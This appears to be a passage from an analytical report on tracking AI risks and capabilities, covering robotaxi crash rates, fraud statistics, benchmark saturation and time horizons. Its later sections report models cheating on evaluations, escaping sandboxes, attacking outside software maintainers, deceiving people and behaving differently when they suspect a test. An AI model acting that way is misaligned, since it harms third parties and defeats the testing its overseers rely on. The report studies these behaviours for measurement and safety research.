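Companies don't have to report their mileage, so the second row is an estimate. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues scaled up figures from Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, using two estimates (49% and 68%) of its share of the industry's miles or crashes, and took the average. Using 68% alone would give a crash rate of about 7.5, and using 49% alone would give about 4.4, both of which are below 9.4.

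A rule change is a bigger problem for the comparison. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that from June 16, 2025, companies no longer had to report some crashes with minor damage, and usually only one company had to report each crash. The reporting probability for minor crashes therefore fell midway through the second year, and the calculation doesn't adjust for this. Suppose 600 of the 2025 reports came after the change, and the old rules would have produced twice as many in that period. The year's total would then have been 1,621 reports, or 8.7 per million miles, and most of the improvement would disappear. Comparing only crashes that caused injuries would avoid much of this problem.

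Waymo publishes such a comparison using its own mileage. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The figures include crashes that were another driver's fault. Injury crashes were 82% less common than for human drivers, the same reduction Waymo reported after 170 million miles. The next 100 million miles must therefore have had about the same reduction, since a much worse record would have lowered the average.

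The human figures come from police records and traffic data for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32% that are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group, independently checked Waymo's crash record for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read crash reports from several companies and kept only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

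TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The rate of 5.5 for self-driving cars in the earlier table includes minor bumps that human drivers rarely report. This difference in reporting is large enough to reverse the conclusion, because comparing 5.5 with the human rate of 4.06 would suggest that self-driving cars are more dangerous than people.

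### Objections to the human comparison

The reduction varies by city. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. If a company expanded mainly into cities like San Francisco, its overall advantage could shrink without any change in its software.

Quartz (2026) reports objections that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, that serious crashes are rare, and that much of the data comes from the company. The first is a good reason not to apply the results to snow or country roads. The rarity of serious crashes is less of a problem. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could plausibly produce 3 crashes if the true average were as high as 9, but even 9 would be about 85% below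 the human figure. Fatal crashes are rarer, so comparing them requires many more miles.

Another objection is that the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. A careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi would rather know how it compares with a sober, attentive person. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect of replacing today's driving, and that nobody has good figures for how many miles sober people drive. Both are fair points about different questions. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

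Crash rates don't show what caused the crashes either. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When a Waymo car made a mistake, the mistake was almost always excessive caution, as when one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. It still makes sense to count every crash when measuring a trend, regardless of fault, because analysts can judge fault differently and a car that brakes too readily may be hit more often.

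None of this shows how safe other companies' cars are. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but couldn't calculate crash rates because neither company had published its driverless mileage. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to require companies to report mileage or near misses. It describes the crash reports as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and can request mileage during an investigation.

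Crash reports without mileage are enough for finding a faulty brake, but not for noticing that a company's crash rate has slowly doubled. NHTSA objects that collecting mileage would add to the work of reporting, which it estimates already takes companies about 19,000 hours a year. One mileage figure per company per month would add little to that, and it would make it possible to calculate crash rates.

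### Why deliberate misuse is harder to measure

A self-driving car records its miles whether or not it crashes, but a criminal who uses AI to attack a bank has no reason to record anything, and a failed attempt may leave no trace that anyone recognises. If attackers succeed in 10 of 1,000 attempts one year and 20 of 10,000 the next, successful attacks have doubled but the success rate has fallen by 80%, perhaps because the banks' defences improved. An outsider who knows only that successful attacks rose from 10 to 20 can't tell whether defences got better or worse.

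Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies. Their main source, the telecoms company Verizon, recorded 117 data breaches at such companies in the year to October 2024 and 50 in the following year, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall at large companies was probably noise, since the organisations that supply Verizon's data change each year and the size of most victims was unknown.

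At the large companies, successful breaches made up about 87% of recorded incidents in the first year and 96% in the second. Banks stop more than one attack in ten, but they probably deal with most failed attacks internally, whereas they have to investigate and disclose breaches. Because the records consist almost entirely of successful attacks, they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

Incident records also rarely show whether an attacker used AI. Mengesha and colleagues assume that nearly every sophisticated attack now does. If that is right, the number of "AI-enabled" attacks could have risen for years because ordinary attackers started using AI, even if they did no more damage than before. The researchers concluded that the question could not be classified.

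Counts of investment scams that use deepfakes have the same problem. Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI had not published a comparable section on AI before, so there is no earlier figure to compare this with. Many victims may also not know that a video was fake. An older estimate suggests that only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to an official body or a consumer bureau, so a modest increase in people's willingness to complain could look like a large rise in fraud.

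The number of Americans online is easy to find, but it is a poor denominator for complaints. About 96% of US adults use the internet, and this share has barely changed since 2023, so any rise in complaints looks like a rise in the harm rate, even if people are receiving ten times as many scam messages and falling for a smaller share of them. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts are growing faster than losses, but they don't have the figures to confirm this.

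AI developers can see some of the missing attempts, because requests that a model refuses still appear in their logs. If developers published the number of blocked and successful attempts they detect, outsiders would have part of a denominator. That count would exclude attackers the developer didn't recognise and anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose files are free to download) on their own computer. A company's misuse rate could also fall while the number of victims stays the same, if it blocks more scams and the scammers move to another company's model.

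## How can capability be tracked when the tests keep changing?

Analysts can compare harm rates across years only if they measure exposure the same way each time. Similarly, they can compare capability scores only if the test and the way it is run stay the same. But Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, finds that benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that leading models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

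### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI coding from its release in August 2024 until 2026. It has 500 problems, each taken from a bug report or request in one of 12 public Python projects. The model edits the project's code to solve the problem, and unit tests (small programs that check specific behaviour) determine whether it succeeded.

As of September 1, 2026, the top three scores on the *SWE-bench Verified* page of Vals AI, a testing company, were 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. The first and third models were four problems apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. A chart of the best score would now be almost flat even if coding ability doubled. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

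High scores may also come partly from memorization, since the problems and their real solutions are public and may have been in a model's training data. Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for Epoch AI, rate this risk as high. Epoch AI blocks internet access during its own runs and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the solution. These steps stop a model from looking up the solution, but it could still reproduce one from its training data.

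Some of the questions are faulty too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

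A score of 97% is surprising if 82 problems are faulty, because the top model failed only 15 problems and so must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. A faulty test may accept only one version of a correct solution, such as one that uses a function name that isn't in the bug report. A model that remembered the original solution would know the name. But the benchmark's developers may also have repaired some tests since the audit, so the score doesn't prove that the model remembered the answers.

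Scores can also change when people run the test differently, as with LLaMA 65B's two results on MMLU. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which labels the benchmark "Flawed", reports that a major upgrade on February 12, 2026 significantly improved models' performance. The upgrade changed the tools, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could process. Epoch AI retested key models and now shows only the new results by default.

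A smaller difference is the number of problems. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 because the others don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This probably matters little, because on a related leaderboard, leaving out the 16 problems Epoch AI excludes would change GPT-5 mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

### FrontierCode as a successor

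A project's maintainers may reject code that passes every test, perhaps because it is hard to read or will cause trouble later. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to test whether maintainers would accept, or "merge", a model's changes. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what "mergeable" means for their project.

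Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page explains how that version is graded. Each submission is scored against a weighted list of criteria, but failing any criterion marked as a "blocker" reduces the score to zero. A run also scores zero if the agent consulted a web page that contained the solution. The result is the average of five attempts.

Cognition released the first version of FrontierCode in June 2026 and *FrontierCode 2.0* in October. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the new version, the best result in Anthropic's comparison, so the test can still measure plenty of improvement. Anyone who wants a series of scores longer than a few months has to connect the two versions, ideally by running several models on both.

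Grading by maintainers' standards measures something closer to what a software company wants to know, but it depends more on judgement. Cognition also sells a coding agent that can appear in the rankings. The results may still be right, but outside maintainers should regrade a sample of them.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, which means the same thing for an old set of tasks and a new one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

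METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, times of one hour and four hours give two hours. The model then gets six runs at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

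P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes people time t. The horizon is h, and b shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model makes 60 runs at each of four task lengths:

| Human time | Successful runs out of 60 | Successes the fitted curve predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 53 | 53.3 |
| 1 hour | 41 | 40.0 |
| 4 hours | 19 | 20.0 |
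| 16 hours | 7 | 6.7 |

The curve that makes these results most likely has h = 2 hours and b = 1. The model's 50% horizon is therefore two hours, although none of the tasks was that long. The same curve gives an 80% chance of success at 30 minutes, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

A model can consistently succeed at some tasks near its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that wants to use a model for a particular job should test it on that job.

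### How fast time horizons are growing

In January 2026, METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the growth rates from the two sets.

| Period and task set | Time for the horizon to double | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, old set | 196 days | 162 to 223 days |
| Since 2023, old set | 165 days | 129 to 211 days |
| Since 2023, new set | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
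| Since 2024, new set | 89 days | Not given |

A doubling time of 131 days means the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year. The interval corresponds to yearly growth of about fivefold to elevenfold.

When METR changed its tasks, its estimates for models it had already tested changed too. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models made the trend line steeper, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

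METR also switched to different testing software, and checked its effect by running five models on the old tasks with both programs. The o3 model's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Some of this variation is chance, since separate runs of the same model give different results. But METR found that the new software gave o3 and GPT-4o significantly lower scores, which suggests these models were sensitive to the instructions or tools.

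Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest measurements, from November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the horizon of GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year.

### Too few long tasks

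As models improve, their horizons depend on the longest tasks, and METR has had few of them. The January set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

With so few tasks, one result can change the horizon a great deal. Suppose an estimate depended only on five 16-hour tasks, with b = 1. If a model solved three, its horizon would be 24 hours, but if it solved four, it would be 64. The real calculation also uses shorter tasks, which make the estimate somewhat more stable, but they provide little information about the limit of a model that solves nearly all of them.

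Published capability estimates can be very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating also makes capability harder to track. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs.

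| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these rules is fully satisfactory. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting the run as a success credits the model for a different skill, and discarding it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

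Longer tasks are expensive to make and to time, but testers can reduce the cost. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, asks agents to recreate existing complex programs without seeing their source code. A tester can compare the copy's behaviour with the original's, however long the work would take a person. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says current agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. METR's November update also added much longer tasks. Timing people is still a problem, because few experts will spend a month on a test.

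### Criticisms of the human-time scale

Some critics question the human times used to measure task length. METR's testers are skilled but new to each project, so they probably take longer than someone who works on it every day. METR also ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including these attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3.

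The doubling time is much more reliable than the horizons themselves, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would double too, but the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error were larger for some task lengths than for others. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, those tasks would look too short and recent progress would look too slow. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

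Another criticism is that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for a model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a constant increase. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

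A model that improved only slightly could have moved quickly through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, multiplying its horizon. The horizon would still correctly describe which tasks the model could do, but its growth would overstate the change in the model's underlying ability. Fithian recommends publishing the horizons together with charts that show how well human time predicts each model's success.

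### Linking tests with the Epoch Capabilities Index

Another way to build a long scale is to link many benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It uses a method similar to item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who took different papers. The basic formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(-a × (ability - difficulty)))

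Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability.

Suppose three models took an old test and a new one, both with a slope of 1:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | Not taken |
| Model Y | 88% | 27% |
| Model Z | Not taken | 73% |

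The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so the old test can have a difficulty of 0. Model X scored 50% on it, so X's ability is also 0. Y scored 88%, which corresponds to an ability 2 units above the test's difficulty, so Y's ability is 2. On the new test, Y scored 27%, which corresponds to an ability 1 unit below the difficulty, so the new test's difficulty is 3. Z scored 73% on the new test, which corresponds to an ability 1 unit above its difficulty, so Z's ability is 4.

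Z is therefore as far above Y as Y is above X, even though X and Z never took the same test. The formula also predicts that Z would score about 98% on the old test. Saturation hides progress because a one-unit improvement raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 96% only to 98.5%.

The link is reliable only if the models that form it have accurate scores. If Y had seen some of the old test's answers and scored 95% instead of 88%, its estimated ability would be about 2.9. The new test's estimated difficulty would then rise to 3.9 and Z's estimated ability to 4.9, even though Z and its score hadn't changed. The real index links its benchmarks through many models, so one bad result matters much less. But if all recent models had seen the answers to the same old benchmark, adding more of them wouldn't remove the error.

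Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. The table shows some scores from September 1, 2026, before the index included GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
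| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The index shows that the last two models are both well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, but their intervals overlap almost completely, so it can't show which of the two is more capable.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The earlier trend was 6 points a year. These estimates are based on only 13 and 10 models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in this index, in METR's horizons and in a set of mathematics tests. But several curves fitted each of these three measures well, so the exact rate is uncertain. A fourth measure,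 which allowed models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

The two scales can also be compared. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If the index rises 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 130 days. METR's own estimate of the doubling time is close to that for the period since 2023 (131 days) but shorter for the period since 2024 (89 days). Agreement between the two scales is limited evidence, because both draw heavily on tasks that a computer can check.

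METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether progress had sped up again. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

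Epoch AI's public values allow a rough check. Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5. The recent rate is about 1.7 times the earlier one, which fits METR's range. But this estimate depends on only three models, and an error of 3 points in the last model's score would change the recent rate by about 4 points a year.

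The index has its own weaknesses. Developers can train models to do well on popular benchmarks, and they may report only their best results. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects independent results to reduce the effect of selective reporting. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score, but even then a specialised model may score low overall and still be excellent at its own job. Adding a new benchmark can also slightly change older models' scores, so quoted scores need a date.

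### Whether the scales describe real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the charts with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

METR would expect a gap between how well AI systems do on its tasks and how well they do on real work. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas real work often depends on other people, unwritten knowledge and goals that are hard to score. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work. The gap is a good reason not to assume that a system with a one-week horizon can do a week of an employee's work.

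Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the charts predicted, which is a stronger objection. If real work were always 33 times harder to complete, the horizon would grow at the same rate on both scales. A widening gap would mean that the charts also overstate how fast AI is progressing in ordinary work. However, four months is a short period, and Naam compared the internal figures with estimated horizons, not METR's direct measurements of the same models.

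METR's November update included some work that is harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), another new test, found much better results in one kind of research judgement. It gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at writing code, which ordinary research benchmarks measure together.

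Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts on each task. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that rate had held exactly for ten months, the best model at the start would have been about a quarter as efficient as the best expert attempts.

The two results are compatible. TasteVal measures how much computing power a researcher needs to make progress on a given problem, whereas METR's test required something new that its researchers would want to use. Eight tasks are also a small sample. But TasteVal has an advantage for tracking capability over a long period, because efficiency has no maximum score and a model can keep improving after it has passed every human expert.

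### Why cost belongs in the record

A score can rise because a model got better or because the tester used more compute. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem. If the tester allows five independent attempts and counts the problem as solved when any of them works, the score will be 83%. Averaging the five attempts, as FrontierCode does, would still give 30%. Both figures are correct, but a chart that mixed them would seem to show rapid progress even if the model hadn't changed.

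Cost can also reveal progress that scores don't show. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question, a drop that a chart of scores alone would have missed.

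The cost in that example fell much faster than average. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, it would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months, but it fell 750-fold. Tracking the cost of a particular ability is therefore a better way to tell when it will become cheap than applying the average.

Falling costs matter for monitoring misuse as well as for planning budgets. If an agent could find a serious software flaw for $10,000, few criminals might try it. At the average rate of decline, the cost would be about $770 a year later and $59 after two years. A record of only the success rate would show no change, although far more people could afford to try.

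A good record includes the number of tokens as well as the price, because a company can cut its prices without changing its model. It is also useful to record how long each task takes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task in a simulation, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Recording the times shows that the newer model was faster as well as better, which is more informative than the seven-point difference in scores alone.

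Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. In most comparisons, setting a model to reason for longer did not make it more accurate. A tester who records only the result at the highest setting could therefore miss a better and cheaper result at a lower one.

### Keeping results that can be rerun or regraded

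A tester can check an old result by rerunning the test, which requires access to the same model, or by regrading the stored runs, which does not. When METR changed its tasks, it could produce new estimates for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the models were no longer available. If a company has withdrawn a model, the stored runs may be the only evidence left.

| What to store | Why it matters |
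|---|---|
| Task version, files, tests and human time | METR changed 53 tasks in its January update and removed 15 |
| Exact model version and provider | A general model name can refer to different versions |
| Tools, agent software and full instructions | Epoch AI's upgrade raised scores on SWE-bench Verified |
| Limits on tokens, time and money | A model may fail only because it ran out of budget |
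| Number of attempts and the result of each | An average of five differs from the best of five |
| Full transcript and final files | Reviewers can look for cheating and apply a new grading rule |
| Grader version and every changed verdict | Later analysts can see whether the model or the grading changed |

The transcript alone may not be enough for regrading. If an agent edited 12 files, a grader needs the finished files and perhaps a copy of the computer environment to run them in. The Every Eval Ever format can hold the settings and individual answers, but a tester still has to save these larger files separately.

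Researchers can use stored runs to measure things that the original test did not. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review code that had passed the automated tests. The code came from runs that Epoch AI had stored. METR found that the maintainers would not have merged many of the changes. The reviews covered only 95 of the 500 problems, but they provided a new measure of old models without new runs.

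Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues used a model to help read their stored transcripts and found that some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and some had misused credit cards in flight-booking tasks. The final scores would not have revealed this behavior. METR also found cheating in some apparently successful runs on long tasks.

When testers find a new kind of cheating, they should search the old transcripts for it too. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 tasks, 10 of them by cheating. If testers check only the newer model, its score falls to 50 and it appears worse than the older one. Graders also make mistakes, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, so testers can't be sure what a model can do even from a complete transcript.

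Publishing full transcripts would reveal the test's questions and often the answers. Future models could learn from them, and the test would lose its value. METR keeps some of its tasks private and runs them only through providers that agree not to retain the data. A tester can protect transcripts too by publishing only the scores and settings at first, giving approved researchers access to the full transcripts, and releasing the transcripts publicly when it retires the test.

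## Can behaviour in tests be compared from one model to the next?

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that includes safety test results and often compares the model's rates of unwanted behaviour with those of earlier models. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reported results from a sandbox, or sealed test environment, that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

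The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% means very little, since measuring it reliably would take more than 100,000 scenarios per model. The drop from 39% is far too large to be chance unless there were very few scenarios. But the drop doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is safer in real use unless both models faced the same scenarios, the grader made the same mistakes on both, and each model acted as it would outside a test. The grader is usually another model that reads each transcript and decides whether the behaviour was harmful.

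The last condition is the most doubtful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as intended.

### Two replications of the summer's incidents

Both Anthropic and AISI built simulations of the incidents in which models attacked outsiders during hacking tests. A second model, called the auditor, ran each simulation and made up the result of every command, so no real system was at risk.

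Anthropic gave models a hacking exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. The company counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious software package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI ran each model two to five times on each of 100 scenarios. The rates below are for attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

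| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: attempted delivery of malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was by far the worst of these models, but their estimates of how much Mythos 5.1 improved on it differ widely. The rate fell by a factor of 2.5 in Anthropic's test and about 180 in AISI's, where Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% is a single run out of 300. Different definitions explain some of the gap, because creating a fake identity was enough to count in Anthropic's test but was only an early stage in AISI's. Anthropic also warns that its rates are probably too high because its auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour.

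The apparent trend also depends on which model the chart starts with. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both older than Mythos 5, took severely harmful actions in only 21% and 22% of Anthropic's runs. A chart starting with Mythos 5 would show rapid improvement, while one starting with Opus 4.6 would show the rate of harmful actions rising sharply and then partly falling.

The models rank differently in another of Anthropic's tests, in which Anthropic gave them ordinary software and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Every released model scored zero in a third test, based on the Hugging Face attack, so that test can't show whether one released model is safer than another. It can detect the behaviour, since a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately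 trained in ways that encouraged cheating carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

### Willingness and ability

A low rate can also mean that a model tried and failed. In AISI's test, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0% for delivering malicious code. When Opus 5.5 stopped short of an attack, its written reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's mostly described practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because a more capable model with the same tendencies might overcome those obstacles.

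Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low for a different reason. It wrote so much reasoning that 153 of its 200 runs hit the limit on text before the limit on turns, which left fewer turns in which to misbehave. Two models can be compared fairly only if they have the same opportunity to misbehave, just as two car companies' crash counts can be compared only if we know how far their cars were driven. Anthropic reduced this problem in its Hugging Face test by making the attack technically easy, so the result depended mainly on whether a model was willing to carry it out.

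Asking models what they would do gives different answers from running a simulation, though it takes far fewer resources. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 from a point in the real incident and added up to 16 clarifications, such as a note that the software maintainer it was attacking had nothing to do with the exercise. With more clarifications, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. Even after the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

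The results also depend on how the question is worded. Six of seven models frequently continued an attack that they said would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Questionnaire results could therefore improve over time while the models' actions stayed the same.

### Models that suspect a test

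A model can suspect that its surroundings are fake, or that someone is testing its alignment, and these suspicions probably affect test results in opposite directions. It may act more recklessly than in real use if it thinks nobody real can be hurt, and more carefully if it thinks someone is checking whether it stays within its limits.

In Anthropic's simulation of the hacking exercise, whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it had treated something in that run as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The model was partly right, because this was a simulation, and it might have behaved differently on the real internet.

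AISI advises evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence anyway. Mythos 5 had also called real people simulated during the live incident, and OpenAI has found models saying they believe they are in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. AISI's advice is sensible for deciding whether a model is dangerous, but it is less helpful for measuring a trend, because suspicion changes between models. GPT-5.6 Sol stated that its tool results were fabricated in 24% of AISI's runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 89%. The rate of attempted delivery rose from 7% to 32% between the same two models. Some of that rise could be because the newer model noticed the simulation more often.

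Suspicion of an alignment test could instead create a fall. If a is the share of runs in which the model suspects such a test, the measured rate is:

measured rate = a × (rate when suspicious) + (1 - a) × (rate when not suspicious)

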